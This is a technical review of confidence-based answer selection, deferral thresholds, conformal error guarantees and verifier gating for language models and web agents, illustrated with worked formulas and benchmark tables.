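Kong and colleagues think high confidence from the start is a bad sign on hard problems, because it means the model has settled on one approach before considering others. One of their examples is a programming problem about paths in a tree, which the model solved in 4 of 128 attempts. The sample with the highest average confidence started from the false assumption that a search should stop when it meets a repeated value, and its code contained the same mistake. The reasoning in the first 2,048 tokens of the correct sample examined whether that assumption was true, and the sample eventually reached the right condition.

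Their score, which they call consilience, therefore rewards confidence at the end and penalises it at the beginning:

S = C_final − α × C_initial

The method scores each sample as C_final − α × C_initial, with α set to 3, and picks the sample with the highest score. C_final is the average token confidence over the last 20% of the reasoning, and C_initial is the average over an equally long stretch near the start, after skipping the first 5% of tokens. Suppose one sample's confidence rises from 9 to 12 and another's rises from 8 to 11.5. Their scores are 12 − 27 = −15 and 11.5 − 24 = −12.5, so the method picks the second sample, although it is less confident at both ends. A sample that is one point less confident early on can be up to three points less confident at the end and still score at least as high.

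Picking the most confident answer raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 65.7% with a single sample to 69.7% with 64. It also helped a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, which drew 32 versions of each large edit before making it and used the confidence score to choose one. The share of issues the agent fixed rose from 23.0% to 26.9% with GPT-OSS-120B, and from 65.3% to 67.3% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the whole set took 18 hours instead of 8.

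These are real gains, but the method has several limits:

- The score still separates right from wrong programs only weakly on hard problems, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.62.
- It depends on leaving out the final answer. When the researchers scored GPT-OSS-120B's whole output on LiveCodeBench, accuracy was 62.2%, which is worse than a single sample.
- The standard settings don't help everywhere. On HMMT 2025, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 52.0% with them and 52.6% with a single sample. Kong and colleagues chose the settings using this model's LiveCodeBench results, so its gains on that set are not an independent test.
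- Voting is much better where it is possible. On GPQA-Diamond, the best version of the score took GPT-OSS-20B from 71.8% to 73.8%, while a vote reached 90.3%.

Tail confidence alone also did worse than a single sample in most of Kong and colleagues' tests, whereas tail entropy always did better than a single sample for Giannone and colleagues' Qwen model. The two teams used different models and scores, and most of Kong and colleagues' models write much longer reasoning. Average token confidence keeps rising with every near-certain token, while median entropy doesn't, so the average may be more likely to give a few wrong samples extreme scores. Nobody seems to have tested both scores on the same samples from a strong reasoning model.

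### Why more samples can make selection worse

Extreme scores matter more as the number of samples grows. Iyengar gives an exact formula for how often the top-scoring sample is correct. He derived it for scores from a verifier, but it applies to any score, as long as the samples are independent attempts at the same task. Divide the scores into bands from lowest to highest. For each band b, let r_b be the share of samples that fall in it, R_b the share that fall in it or below it, and c_b the share of the samples in it that are correct. With N samples, and ties broken at random,

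chance of a correct choice = Σ (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × c_b

The first factor is the probability that the highest-scoring sample falls in band b. It equals R_b^N, the probability that all N samples fall in band b or lower, minus the probability that they all fall below b. This leaves the cases where at least one sample is in b and none is higher. The selected sample is then as likely to be correct as any other sample in that band.

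As the number of samples N grows, at least one will almost certainly land in the highest confidence band, so the accuracy of picking the most confident answer approaches the accuracy of answers in that band. How well the score ranks samples below that band no longer matters.

Suppose that 5% of samples fall in the top band, where only 20% are correct, and that 50% of the rest are correct. A single sample is right with probability 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.50, or 48.5%. With N samples, the formula becomes

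0.95^N × 0.50 + (1 − 0.95^N) × 0.20

which for 64 samples is about 21%. The selection rule has turned a model that is right nearly half the time into one that is wrong four times out of five, and coverage is practically 100%. A majority vote on the same samples would probably succeed, unless almost all the wrong samples gave the same answer.

The AUROC of this score is 0.47, the same as Kong and colleagues measured for GPT-OSS-120B on hard problems. Picking the most confident answer can still be harmful when the AUROC is this close to 0.5, because AUROC averages over all pairs of samples, while selection uses only the highest score.

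Even a fairly good score can fail in this way. In a second example, the top band is the same, but the score does separate the other samples. The lower half of all samples are 30% correct, and the 45% in the middle are 70% correct, which raises the AUROC to 0.65. The table shows how accuracy changes in both examples.

| Number of samples | Score is uninformative below the top band | Score is informative below the top band |
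|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 44.4% | 58.2% |
| 16 | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| 64 | 21.1% | 21.9% |

In the second example, a builder who tested the method with four samples would see an improvement of more than 10 points and might reasonably decide to draw more. Kong and colleagues found much the same pattern with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, where the performance of selection by average confidence improved at first and then fell sharply as they added samples.

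If answers in the top confidence band are the most accurate, then by the same formula, accuracy improves steadily with more samples. In Giannone and colleagues' tests, going from 8 to 128 samples raised the accuracy of entropy selection from 33.8% to 40.0% on HMMT 2025, made almost no difference on AIME 2025, and lowered accuracy from 22.4% to 20.0% on LiveCodeBench. Picking the top-scoring answer can also fail when the score comes from outside the model. Iyengar tested this method with a trained score that combines many judges and reward models. It was 86% to 93% accurate on MATH problems but only about 43% accurate on GPQA, where it did worse than picking at random from the answers that a single judge call had accepted.

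### Which conditions favour which method?

A system can't measure how often its samples are correct, but it can check whether their answers are comparable and whether one answer is well ahead. Voting is the better default when the answers are numbers, options or short phrases and one has a clear lead. The system should convert equivalent answers to one form before counting, since a miscounted vote can make confidence look better than it is. Removing the least confident samples can still help. In Fu and colleagues' results, dropping the bottom 10% carries almost no risk, while keeping only the top 10% can help or hurt much more.

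If the answers are comparable but widely scattered, a vote is close to a random choice, and the most confident sample may be a better choice. The HMMT results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct support this, but the results for Gemma and for Kong and colleagues' models contradict it. Scattered answers are therefore a reason to test confidence on tasks with known answers before relying on it.

When the answers are programs, designs or long texts, a vote is rarely possible, and it is worth comparing the most confident answer with one picked at random. The comparison should use as many samples as the system will draw in practice, because a gain with four samples can become a loss with 64. Confidence is a poor guide when a good answer has to cover a long list of requirements, as in the clinical test.

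Neither method is a safe choice when the answers are scattered and average confidence is low, because few of the samples are likely to be correct. Both also fail on self-consistent errors, where no sample is correct.

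## Where should the threshold be set?

The right threshold depends on how well the extra check works. A check that corrects most wrong answers is worth running even when the model is fairly confident, but one that corrects few and makes some right ones wrong is worth running only on answers that are quite likely to be wrong.

### A threshold from costs

Let c be the chance that the answer is right, L the loss from submitting a wrong answer, and V the loss from running a check. Let d be the chance that the check corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that it makes a right one wrong. Accepting the answer without a check gives an average loss of (1 − c)L.

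Checking costs V, and the final answer can still be wrong in two ways. The answer may have been wrong and the check may have failed to repair it, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − d). Or the answer may have been right and the check may have spoiled it, which has probability ch. Checking is therefore cheaper on average when

V + L[(1 − c)(1 − d) + ch] < (1 − c)L

which simplifies to

c < (d − V/L)/(d + h)

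The table compares two checkers when L is 100 and V is 5.

| d | h | Threshold | Threshold if the check were free | Saving from checking when c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | −3.0 |

An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected loss of 30 if the gate accepts it. Including the check itself, the first checker lowers this to 20.5, while the second raises it to 33. So an answer with this confidence should go to the first checker but not to the second.

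Above a certain confidence, even a free check does harm, because so few answers are wrong that the check spoils more than it fixes. If d is below V/L, the threshold is negative and the check is never worth running.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the system declines to answer. A refusal carries a fixed penalty and never results in a wrong answer, so d is 1, h is 0 and the threshold is 1 − V/L. This formula gives the threshold of 0.8 in the first section's example.

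c has to be a real probability, which a raw confidence score often isn't. A builder can estimate c by grouping labelled tasks by score and finding the fraction of right answers in each group. If 41 of 50 answers with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 are right, c is about 0.82 for that group. This is below the threshold of 0.85, so those answers should go to the first checker. With only 50 answers, the standard error is about 0.05, so the true value could easily be above 0.85.

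Small errors of this kind matter little. The saving from a check is L(d + h) times the distance of c below the threshold, so accepting an answer with c = 0.82 costs only about 1.7 more than checking it. Serious overconfidence matters much more. If the model scores answers at 0.95 when only 65% of them are right, accepting them costs almost 13 more per answer than checking them.

The builder also has to measure d and h, preferably on tasks near the threshold. A verifier that repairs most mistakes on easy tasks may repair few on hard ones, and averages over all tasks would then overstate how well the check works on the tasks the gate would send to it.

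### Is confidence enough to decide?

When the check consists of asking a stronger model, the rule becomes simpler. Suppose the stronger model's answer replaces the first one, and it is wrong with probability e whether or not the first answer was right. Then d is 1 − e and h is e, so the gate should pass the task on when

c < 1 − e − V/L

If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and V/L is 0.05, the threshold is 0.85. Charalampakos and colleagues derive the same rule in a different form, which keeps the cheap model's answer unless its error rate exceeds the expensive model's by more than the cost of the second call divided by the loss from an error.

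A single threshold is then provably the best rule that uses only confidence, provided that two assumptions hold. The two models' errors must be independent, and a higher score must never go with a higher error rate. The evidence on repeated mistakes gives reason to doubt the first assumption. The second fails when the most confident answers are less accurate than those just below them, as in the overconfident top band described in the previous section. The best rule might then be to accept answers with middling scores and check those at both ends. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) avoids the second assumption by sorting agreement into levels and using a deferral rule that doesn't need accuracy to rise from one level to the next.

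For classification, Charalampakos and colleagues use a separate threshold for each class the cheap model can predict. At the best thresholds, the cheap model's error exceeds the expensive model's by the same amount in every class, although the scores may differ. Suppose a score of 0.8 means 95% accuracy when the cheap model predicts "sports" and 70% when it predicts "business". If the expensive model is equally good at both, "business" should have a higher threshold than "sports".

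A larger model can be less accurate than a smaller one. On a set of real and fake news articles, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was right 90% of the time and the 12-billion version 83%, so the method never called the larger model. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that can hand a decision to a slower reasoning model. It found that using confidence to choose which decisions to hand over beat choosing at random only when the fast model's confidence was informative. For one trained model, handing decisions to a weaker reasoning model did not raise accuracy at any threshold.

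Confidence measures how likely the first answer is to be right, but how much deferral helps also depends on how well the stronger model would do on the same task. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives the ideal rule for when asking an expert is free: the model should answer if it is at least as likely as the expert to be right on that input. *EpiArb* (2026), citing earlier work by Jitkrittum and colleagues, notes that confidence alone is not the best guide when the expert is better at some inputs than others.

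Suppose the stronger model is right on 95% of programming tasks and 60% of legal questions, and V/L is again 0.05. The thresholds are then 0.90 for programming and 0.55 for law. An answer with a 70% chance of being right should go to the stronger model if it is a program but not if it is a legal opinion, so the two domains need separate confidence thresholds.

Charalampakos and colleagues call a score sufficient if any two tasks with the same score have the same expected gain from deferring to a larger model. They tested whether confidence is sufficient on six sets of classification, question-answering and translation tasks, with Gemma 3 1B as the smaller model and the 4B or 12B version as the larger one. One predictor estimated the difference in correctness between the two models from confidence alone. Another also used either a numerical representation of the input text or further statistics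 of the smaller model's output probabilities. If confidence were sufficient, this extra information would not improve the predictions.

They found no statistically significant improvement from adding the text, so they used confidence alone. The figures don't really support that conclusion. Adding the text cut the squared prediction error by 39% to 46% on AG News (classifying news articles by topic), by about 31% on the fake news set, and by 16% to 26% on film reviews. It raised the error by 5% to 12% on the other three sets.

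The test used only ten random permutations of the extra information. With the usual formula, its p-value can't fall below 1/11 (about 0.09), so it could not have reached the conventional 0.05 level however useful the text was. The reported p-values all lie between 0.057 and 0.1, and they are no lower where the text helped greatly than where it hurt. Part of the improvement may come from information about the predicted class, which the separate class thresholds already use. Still, the experiment suggests that confidence is not sufficient on at least some tasks.

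The type of task is probably the easiest extra information to use. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) passed the least confident items from one model to the next and varied the share passed on, called the deferral rate. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of items. For a fourth type, every deferral rate above zero lowered accuracy, and a rule fitted on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest always set the rate to zero. A gate that takes the task type as an input can therefore use a different threshold for each type, or not defer at all for some types.

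### A cutoff relative to the batch

The cost rule requires labelled tasks, but some gates need no labels because they compare each task with the others in the same batch. Giannone and colleagues flag a problem for more work if its average entropy is more than one standard deviation above the mean for the problem set. The table shows how this cutoff performed for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over four runs. As before, a problem is hard if at most two of its 32 samples are correct. The last column shows the highest recall possible for the number of problems flagged.

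| Problem set | Hard problems | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.2 of 30 | 6.2 | 68% | 81% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 of 30 | 6.5 | 78% | 50% | 65% |
| AIME 2026 | 7.2 of 30 | 4.2 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| HMMT 2025 | 16.0 of 30 | 7.0 | 90% | 39% | 44% |
| HMMT 2026 | 19.5 of 33 | 5.2 | 96% | 26% | 27% |

On HMMT 2026, nearly every problem that the gate flagged was hard, but it flagged only about a quarter of the hard ones. It missed the rest because it flagged too few problems, not because the entropy ranking was poor. With 5.2 flags for 19.5 hard problems, even a perfect ranking would have found only 27% of them. The gate accepted the other 28 or so problems, and just over half of those were hard.

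The 96% precision is also less impressive than it looks, because 59% of the problems were hard and flagging at random would have averaged 59% precision. On AIME 2024, where 17% of the problems were hard, the gate's 68% precision was four times what random flagging would achieve.

The number of flags hardly changes with the number of hard problems because the cutoff moves with the batch. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, or about 5 of 33. That share cannot exceed one half in any distribution, so the rule will always miss some hard problems in a batch where 59% are hard.

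A cutoff set one standard deviation above the batch mean can miss every hard task when most of the batch is hard. As a simplified example, suppose every easy task has an entropy of 0.2 and every hard task 0.4. In a batch of eight easy and two hard tasks, the mean is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so the cutoff is 0.32 and the gate flags both hard tasks. In a batch of two easy and eight hard tasks, the mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is still 0.08, so the cutoff rises to 0.44 and the gate flags nothing. A fixed cutoff of 0.3 would separate easy and hard tasks perfectly in both batches.

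When every task is easy, small differences in entropy will usually still put a few tasks above the cutoff, so the gate uses extra compute to verify answers that were already right. Whether a task gets verified also depends on which other tasks arrive with it, which makes the rule awkward for a service that receives tasks one at a time.

A relative cutoff makes more sense when the verifier can handle only a fixed share of tasks, because the scores then only have to rank the tasks. But it doesn't show whether that share is large enough. The builder needs some tasks with known answers to check this, if only to measure what fraction of the accepted answers are wrong.

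### Thresholds with an error guarantee

With labelled tasks, one can choose the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate meets a target, as Charalampakos and colleagues do in their algorithm for a single threshold. However, the observed rate on a limited sample can be lower than the true rate by chance, and searching for the lowest acceptable threshold tends to select thresholds where this has happened.

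*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method with a safety margin against this kind of luck. The method applies to language models that judge which of two responses people would prefer, and it counts a verdict as an error if it disagrees with the human verdict. A four-step procedure sets the threshold for each judge.

1. Collect human verdicts on several hundred pairs, usually 500.
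2. Start with a very high threshold and count the judge's errors among the pairs it would accept.
3. Use the binomial distribution to compute an upper limit on the true error rate, at a chosen level of confidence.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps and keep the last one before the upper limit exceeds the target.

The guarantee depends on an error target, α, and the risk of an unlucky sample, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled pairs, the judge agrees with people on at least a fraction 1 − α of the pairs it accepts. This is an average over accepted pairs, so the error rate may be much higher for some kinds of pair.

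If a judge's confidence falls below its threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The main tests used Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old now, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on the model.

The researchers compared three ways of setting the threshold, using 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement on summaries from TL;DR and 85% on conversations from Chatbot Arena. With δ at 0.1, at least 90% of the splits should meet the target.

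| Method | TL;DR: answered share | TL;DR: runs that met the target | Chatbot Arena: answered share | Chatbot Arena: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, lowest threshold with acceptable observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the safety margin | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

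The first method treats the confidence score as a true probability and misses the target almost every time on Chatbot Arena, because the judge is overconfident. The second meets the target about half the time, as expected if the true error rate is about equally likely to be above or below the observed one. Even with the safety margin, the cascade answered about as many pairs as the second method, but it also used two weaker judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the margin's effect.

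The error guarantee holds even for a poor confidence score, but the system can then safely accept only a few pairs. Jung and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's own probability with a measure of agreement across five prompts. Each prompt gave the judge examples of preferences attributed to a different annotator, and they averaged the results. For GPT-4 Turbo on a set of chat responses, this raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 and cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

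### How many labelled tasks?

The same binomial calculation gives the number of labelled tasks needed. If n accepted answers contain no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is

1 − δ^(1/n)

If 300 accepted answers contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), so 300 answers are just enough to show that the rate is below 1%. A single error among them raises the limit to about 1.6%.

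A target error rate of 5% needs 59 accepted answers without an error, while a target of 0.1% needs about 3,000. These numbers include only accepted answers, so if the gate accepts half of all tasks, a builder who wants 300 accepted answers has to run about 600 tasks and label at least the accepted ones.

The formula applies to a threshold chosen in advance. If a builder tries 50 thresholds on the same 300 answers and keeps the one that happened to have no errors, the 1% limit no longer holds. Jung and colleagues avoid this by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. With α and δ both at 10%, the first threshold must accept at least 22 pairs, all without errors, or the procedure stops immediately.

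The binomial calculation also assumes the answers are independent. Ten questions about the same story are weaker evidence than ten about different stories, because one misunderstanding can make several answers wrong.

### A guarantee for voted answers

In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) apply a related method directly to repeated samples. They draw 16 samples per question and score each with a reward model, a judge model or its average token log-probability. They then take a vote over the sampled answers, giving higher-scoring samples more weight. The winning answer's share of the weighted vote is the confidence score, and the system declines to answer unless that share is above a threshold.

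They set the threshold by conformal risk control, a method that works without assumptions about the shape of the data. For a target α and n labelled questions, it takes the lowest threshold at which the share of questions that the system answers wrongly is at most

α − (1 − α)/n

With α at 10% and 200 labelled questions, the limit is 9.55%, so the system may give at most 19 wrong answers on them. Questions it declines to answer don't count as errors, but they are still included in the 200.

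This guarantee bounds the chance that the system answers a new question and gets it wrong. The error rate among accepted answers can be higher. Suppose an unfiltered vote is right on 70% of questions, and the threshold accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The system then answers 56% of all questions correctly and 9% wrongly. This meets a 10% target, but about 14% of the accepted answers (9 of every 65) are wrong.

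With stricter thresholds, the two rates can differ much more. A system that answers only a tenth of questions and gets half of them wrong has an error rate of 5% by the first measure and 50% by the second. A system that never answers meets any target by the first measure. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses the target. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* limits how often this happens and applies to the accepted answers, which is usually what someone relying on the gate wants to know about.

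Gu and colleagues also prove that declining to answer raises accuracy only if right answers clear the threshold more often than wrong ones. In the example, 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones clear it, and accuracy rises from 70% to 86%. If both shares were 50%, the threshold would discard half the answers without making the rest more accurate. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the gap between the two shares was much smaller than on the mathematics sets, and declining to answer helped little.

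The paper's main result is 90.1% accuracy on GSM8K when the system declines fewer than 5% of the questions, compared with 82% for a majority vote. The threshold may account for less than half of this difference. Even if the majority vote got every declined question wrong, removing 5% of the questions would raise its accuracy only from 82% to 86.3%. The rest must come from the weighted vote choosing better answers.

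### Do thresholds transfer to other tasks?

Both guarantees require new tasks to resemble the labelled ones. Gu and colleagues assume exchangeability, which means that the labelled and new tasks were equally likely to arrive in any order. Jung and colleagues assume that all the tasks come independently from the same source. If users start asking harder questions, or the provider updates the model, the guarantees no longer apply. The prompt also has to stay the same, because rewording a request for confidence can move answers across the threshold.

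A mild change between the labelled data and the test data may do little harm. Jung and colleagues split the Chatbot Arena data so that no model had responses in both the labelled pairs and the test pairs. More than 90% of runs still met the target at every level they tried, although the share of pairs answered was slightly lower. But all the pairs came from the same website and involved the same kind of conversation, so this is weak evidence about a change of task.

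Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test in *Jev-ToM*. They gave JEV 11,117 multiple-choice questions from nine benchmarks about what people know, believe, feel and intend, and accepted every answer with a probability of at least 0.90. Each answer's score was a single probability, not a summary of several samples. The results below cover four of the benchmarks and all nine together.

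| Benchmark | Errors without a gate | Answered share | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO | 16.4% | 46.6% | 1.8% (12 of 651) |
| SimpleToM | 40.9% | 46.9% | 34.9% (146 of 418) |
| OpenToM | 40.0% | 62.5% | 29.0% (459 of 1,583) |
| Hi-ToM | 40.3% | 21.4% | 0% (0 of 33) |
| All nine | | 57.4% | 13.0% (826 of 6,376) |

ToMATO and SimpleToM are the most worrying pair because the gate accepts about 47% of the answers on each, but the error rate among accepted answers is 19 times as high on SimpleToM. A builder who monitored only the share of answers accepted would miss this difference. With the first checker in the cost example, accepted SimpleToM answers need a check because only 65% are right, while accepted ToMATO answers don't because 98% are right.

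Testing the 0.90 cutoff only on ToMATO would have given a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the error rate. That limit is somewhat too low even for ToMATO, because the 1,396 questions come from only 40 groups of related questions. The error rate on SimpleToM was more than ten times that limit. Hi-ToM had no errors, but it had only 33 answers, which is enough only to put the error rate below about 9%.

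On ToMATO, about 55% of JEV's right answers and 5% of its wrong ones cleared the cutoff. On SimpleToM, the shares were 52% and 40%, so the score hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. SimpleToM's greater difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because JEV had almost the same overall error rate on Hi-ToM, where none of its wrong answers cleared the cutoff.

SimpleToM includes questions about whether a character knows something and questions that require predicting or judging behaviour that depends on that knowledge. JEV answered 89% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 44% of the behaviour questions, below the 50% expected by chance with two options. This suggests a systematic mistake, so averaging the score over several samples probably wouldn't help much, just as checking whether samples agree misses errors that the model makes consistently.

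Changing the threshold would be enough for some tasks, but probably not for SimpleToM. Accepting only the most confident half of the answers lowered the error rate from 40.9% to about 35% on SimpleToM, compared with 40.0% to 23.3% on OpenToM, which was about as hard overall. A gate for questions like SimpleToM's needs a better confidence score, or it should send all of them for checking if a good enough checker exists.

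Pooling the benchmarks hides these differences. The 13% error rate across all nine is accurate for that mixture of questions, but it is much higher than the rate on ToMATO and much lower than the rate on SimpleToM. A guarantee fitted to pooled questions would have the same problem, and it would no longer hold if the mixture changed. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of task avoids this, but each threshold needs its own labelled questions. If 47% of questions are answered, collecting 300 accepted answers takes about 640 questions for each kind of task, and the 1% limit holds only if none of the 300 is wrong.

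## Does extra checking help the tasks sent to it?

Choosing the right tasks for extra checking helps only if the check improves their results. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) compares three policies on the same tasks: voting with no check, checking every decision, and checking only when the samples disagree.

### A gate for a web agent

The CATTS method applies a gate at every step of a task instead of once at the end. The agent is built on the open model gpt-oss-120b and works in a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling.

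1. The model reads the page and proposes a next action several times, usually five or ten.
2. A further model call groups proposals that mean the same thing, so that two wordings of one search count as one action.
3. The system computes the vote entropy or the margin of the proposals.
4. If the entropy is low or the margin is large, the agent takes the most common action.
5. Otherwise, the same model sees the page again with a list of the candidate actions and their votes, and chooses one.

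The extra check is the call in step 5, called the arbiter in the paper. With five samples and the margin threshold that did best, the agent uses the arbiter when fewer than four samples agree.

The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed and, in brackets, the tokens it used per task. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which a program grades. Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on real websites, and GoBrowse has 341 shorter, easier ones. A language model grades both of these sets. The agent drew five samples per step on WebArena-Lite and Online-Mind2Web, and ten on GoBrowse.

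| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web | GoBrowse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 38.8% (96K) | 22.6% (169K) | 86.9% (47K) |
| Majority vote | 42.4% (460K) | 20.2% (888K) | 88.0% (481K) |
| Always check | 42.8% (442K) | 27.4% (960K) | 88.3% (443K) |
| Check when entropy is high | 45.5% (409K) | 32.0% (922K) | 90.2% (422K) |
| Check when margin is small | 47.9% (405K) | 30.0% (906K) | 90.4% (372K) |

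Gated checking did best on all three sets. It makes extra calls, but on two of the sets it used fewer tokens than voting, probably because the agent finished in fewer steps. It still used at least four times as many tokens as a single sample. On Online-Mind2Web, it beat a single sample by 9.4 points and used more than five times as many tokens. Its lead over voting was 11.8 points, but that exaggerates its value because voting did worse than a single sample.

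Lee and colleagues also chose the threshold in a way that favours the gate. On WebArena-Lite and Online-Mind2Web, they tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 and reported the one that scored best on the test tasks. On WebArena-Lite with five samples, the average over all seven thresholds is 45.6% for the margin gate and 44.8% for the entropy gate. So about two fifths of the margin gate's 5.5-point lead over voting comes from picking the best threshold afterwards.

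The best result may be partly luck. The margin gate completed 79 of the 165 tasks at a threshold of 0.5, but 75 at 0.4 and 73 at 0.6. The researchers say they average WebArena-Lite results over three runs unless noted otherwise, but all 56 gated scores in their threshold comparison correspond to a whole number of tasks. That would be very unlikely for averages of three runs, so each score is probably from a single run. On Online-Mind2Web, which the researchers ran only once, the gate's 4.6-point lead over always checking is little more than one standard error.

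Lee and colleagues also simulated choosing the threshold from a small share of the tasks. When they used 10%, the chosen threshold scored on average 1.0 to 1.8 points below the best one. But they measured this on the whole benchmark, including the tasks used to choose the threshold. The result suggests that the choice among these thresholds matters little, but it doesn't show that the gate would gain as much on new tasks.

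Tests on other models are somewhat better evidence, because a threshold of 0.5 had already worked best for gpt-oss-120b. On WebArena-Lite, Qwen3.5-122B completed 34.5% of tasks with voting, 35.8% with constant checking and 40.6% with the margin gate at 0.5. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 42.2%, 43.2% and 44.0%. Gating probably beats constant checking, but by less than the best results suggest.

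### Where the arbiter helps and where it does harm

The researchers also grouped tasks by their average vote entropy and compared the arbiter with voting in each group. The arbiter lowered the success rate by 4.4 percentage points on tasks with an average entropy below 0.3, but raised it by 4 to 6 points on tasks with higher entropy. A gate relies on this difference, which explains how checking less often can give better results than checking every step.

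The harm comes from the arbiter overruling good decisions. In one task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten sampled actions were to scroll down, which was right, but the arbiter clicked on "Pantry Staples" and the agent never recovered. Across 495 attempts, the agent succeeded 46.9% of the time when the arbiter never overruled a vote with a margin above 0.7, 36.6% when it did so once, and 29.6% when it did so at least twice. Attempt length may explain some of this decline, since more steps give the arbiter more chances to overrule a vote and the agent more chances to fail.

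The samples agreed completely on about 40% of steps, and the gated agent called the arbiter on roughly 40% to 60% of steps. On most of the steps it skipped, all or nearly all the samples agreed, so the arbiter could only confirm their choice or overrule it. Under the rule in the previous section, checking such steps can correct few errors and may overturn correct choices.

### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

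An arbiter compares several candidates, but many verifiers accept or reject one answer at a time. Iyengar derived an exact formula for how accurate a system with such a verifier can be. Let p be the share of a task's samples that are correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer (its true-accept rate), and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one (its false-accept rate). If the system submits a random accepted sample, then

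chance of a correct answer = [tp/s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = tp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample, so the second bracket is the chance that it accepts at least one of N, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first bracket is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. It doesn't depend on N, so it sets a ceiling that more sampling can't raise.

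Suppose t is 0.9 and f is 0.2. If 30% of samples are correct, the ceiling is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. If 5% are correct, it is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.19), or 19%.

| Share of samples correct | Accepted answers that are right | Gain over an unchecked sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 14 points |
| 30% | 66% | 36 points |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

The verifier is equally good in every row, and its approval always multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 4.5 here. If 30% of answers are right before the check, approval raises the odds from 3:7 to 13.5:7, or about 66%. If only 5% are right, it raises them from 1:19 to 4.5:19, or about 19%. A gate that works well selects tasks where few samples are correct, so it sends the verifier the tasks where an approved answer is least likely to be right. The check still improves accuracy on those tasks, but in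 the 5% case about four in five approved answers are wrong, so approval is not enough to treat them as verified.

When 5% of samples are correct, the verifier would have to be 171 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one for 90% of accepted answers to be correct. If it accepts 90% of right answers, it can accept at most about 0.5% of wrong ones. When 30% of samples are correct, the same verifier could accept about 4% of wrong answers and still meet the 90% target.

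More sampling makes the problem less visible. With eight samples on a task where 5% are correct, this verifier accepts at least one answer 88% of the time, although a correct one is present only 34% of the time. When all 32 samples are wrong, it would accept at least one 99.9% of the time, whereas a perfect verifier would reject them all. This calculation assumes its verdicts on different samples are independent. If the 32 samples all give the same wrong answer for the same reasons, the verifier will tend to accept all or none of them, and the chance of a false acceptance will be closer to 20%.

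*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of verifier errors by randomly flipping a fixed share of a perfect verifier's verdicts. The paper used 512 GSM8K questions, with 32 samples each from a small model whose samples were correct 20.9% of the time.

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |
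| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |

A verifier that is right 70% of the time did much worse here than a vote, which needs no verifier. A verifier that checked only the answer's format scored 21.3%, about the same as choosing at random.

### Verifiers on hard problems

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that t and f, which we have so far treated as constant, vary between tasks. The study used 15 models, mostly open ones with 2 to 72 billion parameters, to solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, and to check one another's solutions. Verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct solutions on harder problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty.

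This lowers the ceiling further on hard tasks. If the true-accept rate in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when only 5% of samples are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 19% to about 14%.

Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason in the verifiers' written reasoning. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so on a hard problem it may reject a correct solution because its own is wrong. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of correct solutions contained this kind of mistake. A check that works by solving the task again tends to fail on the same tasks as the original attempt.

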